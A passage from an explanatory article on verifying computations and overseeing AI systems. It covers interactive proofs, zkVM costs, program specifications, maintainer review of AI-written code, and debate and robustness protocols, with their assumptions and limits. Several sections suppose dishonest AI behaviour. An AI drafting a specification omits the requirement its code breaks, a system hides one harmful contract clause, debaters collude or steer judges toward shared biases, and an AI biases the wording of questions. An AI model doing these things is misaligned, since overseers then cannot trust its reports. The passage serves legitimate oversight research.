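where b and c run over the gates of layer i + 1. The functions add and mult extend the circuit's wiring diagram. For example, add is 1 if gate z adds the outputs of b and c. The sumcheck protocol turns a claim about one layer into claims about two values in the next, and a further step merges these into one. The last claim concerns the extension of the input. The verifier has the input, so it can compute this value without asking anyone. It also needs the wiring functions at random points, which is easy if the circuit has a regular structure.

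Most published figures on proving costs come from the blockchain Ethereum, which adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. In 2025, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, the company Succinct needed 200 graphics cards to prove a block in 10.3 seconds on average. That July, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of proving 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, on equipment costing at most $100,000 and drawing at most 10 kilowatts. By December, it reported that zkVMs had met the speed target on such hardware and that costs had fallen 45-fold, but warned that many of these systems reach their stated security only if unproven mathematical conjectures are true. In 2026, according to ethpanda's *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗*, the company Brevis brought the average down to 6.1 seconds with 16 graphics cards, down from the 64 it had used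 before.

Proving a run still takes far more computation than the run itself. A proof is worthwhile when many people need to check the same long computation, but a maintainer who doubts the output 22 would just rerun the function.

### Every input of a fixed size

The proof that the function returned 22 is valid, although 22 is the wrong answer. To find such errors, the maintainers need a specification. Suppose it requires the function to return the average of its two inputs, rounded down, for all 65,536 possible pairs.

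The function fails whenever a + b is at least 256, because the sum wraps around and the result is exactly 128 too low. For each a, exactly a values of b cause a failure, so there are 0 + 1 + … + 255 = 32,640 failing pairs. A test suite that used only dark pixels, with values below 128, would find none of them.

One failing pair is enough to prove that the function is wrong. To prove that a function never fails, we can count its failures with a polynomial. Write a and b in binary, with a₀ and b₀ as the lowest bits. In each column of the addition, the carry is 1 if at least two of the three incoming bits are 1, so it is the majority function again:

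$$c_1=a_0b_0,\qquad c_{i+1}=a_ib_i+c_i\,(a_i+b_i-2a_ib_i).$$

The last carry, c₈, is 1 exactly when the function fails. The claim "there are no failures" therefore becomes

$$\sum_{a,b} c_8(a,b)=0,$$

and the two parties can run the sumcheck protocol on it. If the highest bit of a stays open in the first round, the honest message is 16,384a₇ + 8,128, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32,640. The verifier's final evaluation of c₈ takes 15 multiplications. In the integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, a false claim of zero survives with probability at most 16/2⁶¹, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

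The prime has to exceed the number of inputs, as with any count. A verifier working modulo 17 would accept the faulty function, because 32,640 is 17 × 1,920.

Here the polynomial is multilinear, so we could get the count without a prover by evaluating it with every bit set to 1/2, which gives 255/512. This shortcut doesn't work for most programs.

An interactive proof keeps the verifier's work small, but the honest prover still has to establish the answer, and its work can double with every additional input bit. Two 8-bit numbers give 65,536 cases. Two 32-bit numbers give 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take almost 600 years to check at a billion cases per second. The faster counting algorithms of October 2026 offer limited help, because their running time depends on the number of variables in a formula, and a program rewritten as such a formula has a variable for almost every gate as well as for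 each input bit.

### Inputs of any size

Some programs accept inputs of any length, such as a library that averages numbers with any number of digits. The sum over all inputs then has infinitely many terms, and no polynomial in a fixed number of variables covers them all.

A better encoding would not help. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For our specification, given any program P, we can write an averaging function that first runs P for a steps. It returns the average plus one if P has finished by then, and the correct average otherwise. This function is correct on all inputs exactly when P never finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every P.

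An untrusted prover does not remove this limit. If a claim has an interactive proof, an algorithm can in principle decide whether the claim is true by calculating how often the best possible prover would convince the verifier. So no protocol can cover all correct programs with unbounded inputs.

A particular program may still have a short proof that covers infinitely many inputs. For single bits, a + b equals 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b), where XOR is 1 if the bits differ. Adding up the columns shows that the same equation holds for numbers of any length. The average is therefore (a AND b) plus half of (a XOR b), rounded down, and computing it this way never needs an extra bit to store an intermediate result.

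In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program can check every step of such an argument, so the maintainers don't have to trust whoever wrote it. AI systems can write long proofs like this, as they did for VP ≠ VNP. The time it takes to check a proof depends on its length, not on the number of inputs. But in any given system of axioms, some correct programs have no proof of correctness. If they all had one, a computer could decide whether any averaging function of the kind above is correct by searching for a proof and a failing input at the same time.

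The best-known large-scale example of this approach is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C code match a specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

### What the specification leaves out

A valid proof that a program is correct can rest on assumptions that don't hold on the computer where the program runs. In the 1980s, Jon Bentley published a correctness proof for binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which an item could be. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that the version he had written for Java's standard library had contained a bug for about nine years. The code computed the midpoint of the range as (low + high)/2, and for lists of more than a billion items the sum can overflow, because Java's standard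 integers stop at 2,147,483,647. Bentley's program had the same flaw, which his proof missed because it treated whole numbers as unlimited.

A specification may also omit something that seemed too obvious to write down. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so the maintainers have to add that the output must contain the same items as the input.

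A sensible rule can be dangerous in the wrong place. Wen and colleagues mention that a RISC-V processor returns −1 when asked to divide by zero. Suppose a thermostat averages its sensor readings by dividing their sum by the number of readings. If every sensor fails, that number is zero and the average may come out as −1. A zkVM could prove that this was the correct output. Whether this matters depends on what the heating does at −1 degrees and how often the sensors fail, and people have to examine the building to find out.

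### What maintainers accept

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured how often code that passes its tests still fails human review. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades solutions with automated tests, and 265 had passed. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was just badly written, but some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

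The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting to close much of it. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes they reviewed that their projects had already merged, perhaps partly because the projects' usual automated checks were unavailable. Still, this means that "should this change be merged?" has no fixed table of answers, even for a complete patch in a known project. The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

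The coding company Cognition has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark, FrontierCode. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain how the first version checks each standard:

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs tests, sometimes after a language model has adapted them to the solution |
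| Nothing else breaks, and the formatting is right | Runs the project's own commands |
| The new tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits the files and lines changed, sometimes with a language model's review |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | Asks a language model to compare it with written instructions |

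Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, keeps this method but uses larger tasks and 43% more "blockers", the criteria a maintainer would insist on. It also puts more weight on unstated requirements. For instance, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code, a good solution also fixes the same bug in a similar part. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

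At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, so Fable 5.2 would satisfy the maintainers' hard requirements on about half the tasks or more. Small differences between models mean little, because the version used in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* has only 132 tasks. A language model assigns the readability grades by applying the maintainers' criteria, so the grades could differ from the maintainers' own judgments of the same code.

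### How much a better specification can settle

One FrontierCode task shows both the promise and the difficulty of writing more down. It asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, that a program should use to print all its warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The result on the screen is the same, but the solution fails a blocker. If someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, these warnings would be split between the file and the error output.

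Both versions behave identically on every input, so no specification of the program's output can distinguish them. A short program could distinguish them by checking a rule about the source code, such as "no part of a warning may bypass LOG_WARNING", and a zkVM could prove the result. The hard part was realizing that the project needed this rule, which took someone who could imagine how the code might change.

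FrontierCode also gives an idea of the effort involved. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours per task. FrontierCode tested its criteria with deliberately bad solutions meant to pass them, and with unusual but valid solutions to see whether the criteria wrongly rejected them. This work found problems. In 80% of the tasks in the second version, the reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and one automated audit found a security hole in a project's own code.

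Collecting existing tests takes less work but is less reliable. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to validate a particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. METR's maintainers found the opposite error, in which tests accept bad solutions.

A specification saves the most work when it is short and many programs can share it. The requirement for sorting fits in a sentence and applies to every sorting program. seL4's specification is almost 5,000 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and people have to judge whether it describes the system they want. For a one-off change to an image editor, a complete specification could easily be longer than the code.

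An AI system can draft the specification too, but the maintainers then have to review the draft. A system trained to get its changes merged could leave out the one requirement that its code violates, and every proof about the remaining requirements would still be valid.

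## Oversight protocols that assume weaker structure

Software maintainers, doctors and moral philosophers can rarely list all their rules. If nobody can supply a formula, a protocol might still work without the polynomial, depending on which properties of polynomials the proofs use.

### A proof without polynomials

*IP = PSPACE Using Error-Correcting Codes* (Meir, 2013) proves Shamir's theorem without using polynomials. An error-correcting code turns each message into a longer codeword, so that any two codewords differ in many places. Low-degree polynomials form one such code, and Meir asked whether any other code would work in the proof.

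The codes in the proof resemble a spreadsheet with totals. Suppose a panel decides whether to prescribe each of two drugs to each of two patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In every row and column of the table, the third number is the sum of the first two, so reversing one decision changes four of the nine numbers. A code that applies one rule along every dimension of a table is called a tensor code. Polynomials with a bounded power in each variable also form a tensor code.

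Meir showed that the sumcheck protocol works with any tensor code. In each round the prover sends a sum of parallel lines of the table, which follows the same rule as each line. A false message is therefore a different codeword from the true one, so checking a random position can expose it. The rule has to be much stronger than simple totals, because with totals, reversing one answer in a 20-dimensional table would change only (2/3)²⁰ of the entries, or 0.03%.

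Arithmetization turns AND into multiplication, so it needs a second property, which is that the products of codewords must also belong to a code with large distance. Low-degree polynomials have this property because the product of two of them is a polynomial of only somewhat higher degree. But multiplication can break a rule based on totals. In both (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 4), the last entry is the sum of the first two, but multiplying them entry by entry gives (3, 2, 12), and 3 + 2 is 5. Meir therefore constructed "multiplication codes", which do have the second property.

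The proof then compares two codewords that agree on all real questions. The first encodes the full list of answers, and the verifier could never compute its entries alone. The second comes from the formula, so the verifier can compute any of its entries. Because the two agree on the real questions, the sumcheck protocol can reduce a claim about the first to a claim about the second, but the verifier still needs a formula at the end.

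A better code would not help the clinic's panel either. A total is easier to interpret than a field point, but someone has to know the decisions that go into it. Suppose reversing any one decision changes at least 90% of a codeword's entries. Then the average entry depends on at least 90% of the decisions, which is more than 940,000 for the clinic. This bound follows from the code's distance alone, so it holds for every code with that distance.

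### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

A protocol needs this amplification only if a single wrong answer matters. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a changed answer leads to different later queries, the program continues with those queries, and only the original change counts toward the fraction.

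For such computations they have a protocol that queries the judge only about real questions:

1. The prover runs the program and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short commitment to the whole record, in the form of a hash tree.
3. It proves that it knows a record that matches the commitment and leads the program to accept. This step doesn't involve the judge.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
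5. The verifier puts those questions to the judge and accepts only if every answer matches.

For ε = 0.01, the verifier asks the judge 200 questions, however many the program asks. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Chen and colleagues give a more cautious bound of one half per run, which allows for a failure of the cryptography. To reduce the 13% to one in a million, the verifier would need about 1,375 checks. That is much less work than checking every answer when a program asks a million questions, but not when it asks one question about each clause of a 1,000-clause contract.

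The commitment is secure only against provers with limited computing power. A second protocol drops this assumption, but the verifier's work then has one part that grows with ε times the number of questions and another that grows with 1/ε. A program that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier can choose a smaller ε to balance the two parts. For a million questions, the parts are equal at ε = 0.001, which means roughly a thousand judgments, ignoring other factors.

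The proof uses robustness only when the claim is false. In the contract example, it requires every unacceptable contract to remain unacceptable after we reverse 1% of the lawyer's verdicts, so a bad contract must have more than ten bad clauses. A contract with one harmful clause violates this requirement, and a dishonest AI system would have a strong incentive to write such a contract.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. One could rephrase each question, or ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, and all of them reject the bad one. Changing the result now requires altering 51 of the 101,000 verdicts, so ε is about 0.05% and the verifier needs 4,040 checks. This is far fewer than 101,000, but four times as many as asking one lawyer about every clause. Adding more lawyers would not help, because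 the number of verdicts needed to change the result grows in proportion to the total.

Robustness is more plausible for claims about aggregates, such as "most of these 10,000 summaries are accurate", as long as the true share isn't close to half. But an overseer could check that claim by ordinary sampling, without a proof. The protocol becomes useful when the program does something more complicated with the answers, such as using earlier ones to choose later questions. Such programs, however, often have a decisive early step. If the first question is whether English or French law governs the contract, one wrong answer can send the program down the wrong branch and change the output.

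Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that human judgment is error-prone, so an output that depended on a few answers would not mean much. This argument works well for surveys. But if the verdict on an important clause in a contract is unreliable, the sensible response is to examine the clause more carefully.

### An opponent who points to the mistake

A single verifier can't find one bad clause among a thousand without reading most of them, but an opponent could point it out. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analysed a version in which an honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than solving the problem takes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* summarizes the simplest protocol:

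1. The first debater writes out every step of the computation, including a predicted answer for each question to the judge.
2. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks that step, with at most one question to the judge.

This works even for the parity claim on which every single-prover protocol failed, that the clinic's panel prescribes the drug on an odd number of forms. The first debater lists all 1,048,576 decisions, noting after each whether the number of prescriptions so far is odd. If the final answer is wrong, at least one line is wrong, and an honest opponent points to it. The panel then has to decide only one form.

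The protocol needs no low-degree extension because the opponent searches for the error and shows the verifier where to look. The verifier can then check the original error directly, so the method works with any oracle, including human judgment.

The debaters can also avoid writing out every step. The first debater states the computation's state at the halfway point, and the second says which half contains the mistake. They then divide that half in the same way. Twenty rounds narrow a computation of a million steps to a single step.

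In exchange, the overseer has to rely on the two systems competing. Chen and colleagues note that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and incentives that make them oppose each other. If both systems prefer the same false answer, neither will point out the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and that people could in principle have checked the whole argument step by step. After training, the overseer no longer consults people and accepts the first debater's answer unless the second objects.

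### Judges who answer with probabilities

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judges who say yes with some probability. At each step the first debater states this probability, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number to decide which answer the rest of the computation uses. If the second debater disputes a stated probability, it stops the debate, and the verifier puts that one question to many people.

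Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and the first debater excludes one, predicting that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study. The first debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

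This lets a debater cheat in a new way, by being slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose lawyers approve each of 1,000 clauses with probability 0.997. The chance that they approve all of them is about 5%. A debater that claims 0.999 for each clause would raise the estimate to 37%, but detecting the error in a single clause would take thousands of verdicts on it.

The protocol therefore requires a Lipschitz condition. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing every answer's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. The number of judgments needed grows with K², so everything depends on how large K is:

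| Computation | K |
|---|---|
| Ask one random person one question | about 1 |
| Ask 101 random people and take the majority, when 90% agree | about 2 |
| Ask 101 random people and take the majority, when they are evenly divided | about 8 |
| Require approval of all 1,000 clauses, when each approval is certain | about 1,000 |

For the contract, K² is a million, so the protocol saves no judgments. It saves them only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. Even for K = 1, the constants in the paper require about 20 million judgments of the disputed question. These constants are not optimized, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

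### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write the full argument in steps that people can judge. An AI system may quickly reach a conclusion that would take billions of steps to justify in a human-readable argument. The obvious solution is to break the claim into a few subclaims, let the opponent choose one, and repeat until a person can judge the chosen subclaim.

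Debate runs into the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020 after it appeared in experiments with human debaters. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so one of the subclaims must be false. But neither can factor the number, so the honest opponent doesn't know which range to challenge.

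*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a remedy in which the opponent multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the first debater about the factors of the product. If the copy falsely claims to know the answer, the opponent can prove the claim is false because it chose the primes. This requires constructing problems that look like the original but have a known answer. For some problems, including certain puzzles based on hash functions, that is as hard as solving the original.

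*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate in which one debater, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to assign each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward if it is right. People judge only the last subclaim.

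Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can give each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator's probabilities can also depend on the assumed answers to earlier subclaims, so they can represent that exactly one is false without identifying it.

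The same method lets an estimator defeat a good argument by slightly doubting every part of it. The theorem therefore requires stability. A decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if errors below ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the main claim's probability by less than ρε. The main result uses ρ = 1/2, so an error must shrink by at least half from one level to the next.

A list of claims that must all hold never meets this condition. If ten subclaims are certainly true but the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99, the main claim's probability falls from 1 to 0.904. This change of 0.096 exceeds the limit, which is 0.005 for ε = 0.01. If each subclaim instead has three independent pieces of evidence and holds when at least two of them do, giving each piece a probability of 0.99 changes the result by only about 0.003, so the decomposition is stable.

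Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters only for usefulness. Without it, an honest prover may be unable to win with a correct argument, but an honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover. In their example of a proposed change to a program, the author can win by supplying enough tests, even though no single test is conclusive. But if the code has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can give it a low probability of being correct.

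Their theorem concerns average rewards in training, not the outcome of each debate. If training reaches the intended equilibrium, the prover's answers are correct with probability above 1 − 4ε, or 96% for ε = 0.01. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more includes a factor of 4ⁿ for n subclaims, which is about a million for ten subclaims. If each subclaim has three pieces of evidence, there are 30 questions per round and the factor rises to about 10¹⁸. A trained estimator might need much less computing power, but the proof only shows that a suitable estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry it out in practice.

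### When judges share an error

Voting protects against errors only if they are independent. Suppose each of 101 lawyers misjudges 10% of clauses. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them misjudge a given clause is about 10⁻²⁴. If they all misread the same 10% of clauses, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook, the majority is wrong on 10% of clauses. Adding more lawyers with the same training would not change that rate.

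Rephrasing has the same weakness. Going by the percentages in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a poll that mixed their two wordings would favour the safe programme if more than 56% of its questions described people being saved rather than people dying. Whoever chooses the wordings can therefore choose the result, including an AI system that drafts them for the overseer.

For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how majority voting can make an argument stable if every question to the judge has enough independent supporting evidence. Three-way voting at each of five levels would take 3⁵ = 243 pieces of evidence per question. Independence matters for safety because if the pieces are secretly related, the vote may strongly favor a false claim. The researchers acknowledge that the protocol doesn't check independence and that asking the judge can't establish it. Someone must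 know how the evidence was produced, for example whether two studies used the same patients.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of open research problems, describes human biases as highly correlated over time and between judges. Its open problems include how to recognize independent evidence in practice and whether an estimator could block questions that exploit a systematic bias.

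One possible defence is to let the second debater overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions. The first debater could then win only with an argument that would hold even if the judge were wrong about any set of questions that small. But it is hard to decide which questions the fraction should be measured over. Judges may be wrong on only 0.1% of the questions that lawyers normally receive, but debaters trained to win may steer most debates towards that 0.1%. The defence can also block correct arguments. If pension law accounts for 0.1% of normal questions, a debater allowed to overrule 0.1% could reject every answer about pensions and win all debates on the subject. Setting the fraction would also require an estimate of how often the judges are wrong. Teams of experts with more time could provide one for some questions, but they may share the judges' biases.

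### Arguments with a decisive step

Even with independent evidence, an argument may depend on one step that has no substitute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people already distrust such arguments when the evidence is uncertain. For example, researchers who combine many studies often leave out each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Such distrust is reasonable for a question about caffeine and learning, but a mathematical proof can be sound even when every step is essential, and a contract can be good only if every clause is.

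UK AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one unstable step. An AI system may have to work out what a vague request means before it can offer any evidence, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. The existing theorems assume that both debaters know such steps, which the institute calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suggests that a protocol that prevented deliberate mistakes might need less stability, because accidental ones may do less damage, but nobody has yet turned this into a theorem.

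The institute also asks whether stability could be better defined, and whether something like error correction in computing could make unstable arguments stable. Engineers can build reliable circuits from unreliable parts by repeating the parts and taking majority votes. The voting construction for debate adapts this idea from John von Neumann, but the parts he considered failed independently.

### What experiments have tested

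Experiments with language models offer some support for debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time after one, while weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine, which made many disputes easy to check. The experiments did not measure robustness, stability or the independence of human errors.

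For new experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the debaters different roles and having the estimator state explicit probabilities. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks meet their robustness condition. One could test a task by running a program, altering 1% of the recorded answers and checking whether the output changes. Choosing those answers at random would make the test weak, because the condition must hold for the worst possible choice. If a contract has one bad clause among 1,000, altering ten random verdicts would miss that clause in 99 trials out of 100, and the contract would look robust each time.

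## Relations between answers that are learned from data

In every protocol so far, someone had to supply the structure in advance, as a formula, a robust computation or independent evidence. Self-correction requires only a relation between answers, which a computer can search for in examples. Researchers have found such relations for mathematical functions, language models and image classifiers.

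### Finding self-reductions by regression

Erata and colleagues built Bitween, a program that looks for random self-reductions. It needs only a program that computes some function f, and works as follows:

1. Pick random numbers x and r, and run the program on x, r, x + r, x − r and xr.
2. Multiply the results together in every combination up to degree 2 or 3.
3. Use linear regression to find a weighted sum of these products that equals one of the results.
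4. Drop the terms with small weights and fit again, until only a few remain, then round the weights to simple fractions.
5. Check the resulting equation with computer algebra.

The researchers tried this on 80 functions, including logarithms, trigonometric functions and functions used inside neural networks. Bitween found self-reductions for 43 of them. It found them for 64 (80%) when a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could propose other inputs to query and use the regression and algebra tools. For example, Bitween found no self-reduction for f(x) = e^(x²) with the fixed inputs, but querying √(x² + y²) gives f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). Without the tools, the same language model found self-reductions for 64% of the functions and proposed 172 equations that failed the algebra check, compared with 26 when it had the tools.

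One of the discoveries concerns the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which statisticians use to turn a risk score into a probability. From 15 random samples, Bitween found what the researchers believe is its first known self-reduction. If we write u for σ(x + r) and v for σ(r), it is equivalent to

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{u(1-v)}{u(1-v)+v(1-u)}.$$

The equation is easier to understand in terms of odds. A probability of σ(x) corresponds to odds of e^x, so the odds at x + r are the odds at x times the odds at r. Suppose σ(x + r) = 0.9 and σ(r) = 0.75. The odds are then 9 at x + r and 3 at r. Dividing gives odds of 3 at x, so σ(x) = 0.75, and the equation gives the same result.

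All 80 functions are mathematical, and their inputs are numbers that one can add and multiply. (The researchers also tried 17 functions of matrices and other algebraic objects, with similar success.) There are no such operations on patients. Even if the clinic panel's probability of prescribing depended on a risk score in this way, someone would have to find patients whose scores were exactly r and x + r. The algebra check also requires a formula for f. There is no formula for a panel's decisions, so one could only test a proposed equation on more examples.

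### Predicting one prompt from others

Language models have learned relations between their own outputs. At each step, a model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arranged these scores in a large table. Each row stands for a prompt, and each column for a continuation paired with a possible next token. A table has rank at most d if every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows.

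No real model's table has an exact low rank, so the researchers measured how well a low-rank table could approximate it. They used up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations, with 50 likely next tokens for each continuation. A table's singular values show how much each additional rank contributes. For OLMo-7b, an open seven-billion-parameter model, the i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^(−0.54). For the smaller OLMo-1b before training, the exponent was about −0.37.

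If the exponent is above 0.5, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so a fixed rank achieves any given relative accuracy, however large the table becomes. Below 0.5, the rank must grow in proportion to the table. So training creates the structure, but 0.54 is only just above the threshold. If the same power law held for an unlimited table, a rank of about 8,600 would account for half of the sum of squares, and a rank of about 40 trillion would account for 90%.

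Relations between rows let us predict one prompt's outputs from those of other prompts. Suppose the logits for "yes" after three follow-up questions are 2, 0 and 1 for prompt A, 0, 4 and 1 for prompt B, and 1, 2 and 1 for a target prompt. The target's row is half of A's plus half of B's. If a fourth question gives 3 for A and −1 for B, we predict 1 for the target.

Golowich and colleagues tested this with 50 target prompts from Wikipedia. For each one, they recorded the model's logits after many different continuations and used regression to write them as a weighted sum of the logits for other prompts. They then generated five 15-token continuations of each target without showing the model the target again. At each step, they added the text generated so far to each of the other prompts, combined the resulting logits using the weights, and drew the next token.

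The resulting predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of three alternatives: weights fitted only to the first token, the same model with a shorter memory of the text, and an earlier version from training. In a harder test, the researchers shuffled the tokens of all the other prompts and of the continuations used for fitting, so that both became nonsense. The errors were generally larger than in the first test but still smaller than those of the alternatives, and most of the generated texts clearly reflected the target's content.

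To fit the regression, however, the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt with every continuation used in the fit. The method therefore predicts a model's further answers about a case from its earlier answers about the same case. The researchers found similar relations in different models, so they expect a second, perhaps weaker model could supply the weights, but they did not test this.

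Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proved that an algorithm can efficiently learn an approximate copy of a language model with low logit rank by querying its logits. The algorithm has to choose its own prompts, because even a model of rank 2 can contain a noisy parity of unknown bits, which researchers believe is infeasible to learn from random samples. The theorem also requires the average error of a rank-d approximation to shrink as a high power of 1/d. For OLMo2-1b it shrank only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank.

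### Recovering predictions from mixed inputs

When a model runs on many machines, a slow or broken machine can delay a prediction, so engineers want to recover its answer from the other machines' answers. *Parity Models* (2019) introduced a learned solution. In its simplest form, two machines each make a prediction about one image, and a third receives the pixel-by-pixel sum of the two images. A neural network on the third machine has learned to output the sum of the two predictions. If the first machine fails, subtracting the second machine's prediction from this sum gives an approximation of the missing one. The paper applied the method to image classification, speech recognition and locating objects in images.

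Later methods can use the original model throughout. In *NeRCC* (Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2024), the system fits a smooth curve through the inputs and runs the model at other points on the curve. It then fits a second curve through the outputs and uses it to estimate the model's outputs for the original inputs. This is similar to self-correction along a line, but it relies on smoothness instead of low degree. On several image classifiers, NeRCC outperformed earlier methods by up to 23%. *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing* (Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) proves that if up to S of N machines fail to respond, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as S³/N³. Doubling the number of machines therefore divides the bound by eight if S stays the same.

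*ApproxIFER* (2021) also handles machines that return wrong predictions. For K inputs and up to E faulty machines, it needs 2K + 2E machines, while a majority vote over copies of each input needs (2E + 1)K. For eight inputs and two faulty machines, that is 20 machines instead of 40. ApproxIFER is less accurate, though, because it only approximates the model's predictions, which voting returns exactly. The experiments also placed the faulty machines at random, which is easier to handle than an attacker who chooses them.

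A mixture of two photographs has no correct label, but the method still works because it only has to recover what the model would have predicted for each original. If the model classifies every wolf as a dog, the recovered prediction for a wolf will also be "dog".

### When the relation holds for a falsehood

Self-correction has the same limitation. It repairs departures from the function a program mostly computes, whether or not that is the right function. Suppose a program should compute the majority of three votes but actually computes abc, which is 1 only if the vote is unanimous. This polynomial also has degree 3, so it satisfies the same relation. On the line we used to recover the vote (1,1,0), its values are 4, 6, 8 and 1, and the shortcut gives

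4(4) − 6(6) + 4(8) − 1 = 11,

which is 0 modulo 11. Self-correction confirms the wrong answer. If someone patched the program to return the right answer for all eight real votes, self-correction would still return 0 for (1,1,0), because the patch would change almost none of the field points.

Bitween's equation for the sigmoid also has many solutions, including σ(cx) for any constant c. A program that mistakenly doubled every risk score would compute σ(2x) and still satisfy the equation exactly. One trusted value at any x other than 0 determines c, but that value can't come from the equation.

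Low-degree tests don't identify the right polynomial either. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) states a theorem that a function must be close to some low-degree polynomial if it usually looks like one along lines parallel to the axes. The majority and unanimity polynomials both pass such a test every time. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes a test for whether a polynomial is zero at every Boolean point. The prover supplies additional polynomials that exist only if the first polynomial is zero at all of those points, and the verifier compares the polynomials at random field points. To use this test on a panel's decisions, the verifier would have to subtract a polynomial for the correct decisions from the panel's polynomial, but it doesn't have the polynomial for the correct decisions.

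For language models, researchers have tried an even simpler relation. The probability of a claim and the probability of its negation should add up to 1. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) used this to look for what a model knows without any labelled answers. The method trains a small classifier p on the model's internal activations by minimizing

$$\bigl[p(x)-(1-p(\text{not }x))\bigr]^2+\min\{p(x),\,p(\text{not }x)\}^2.$$

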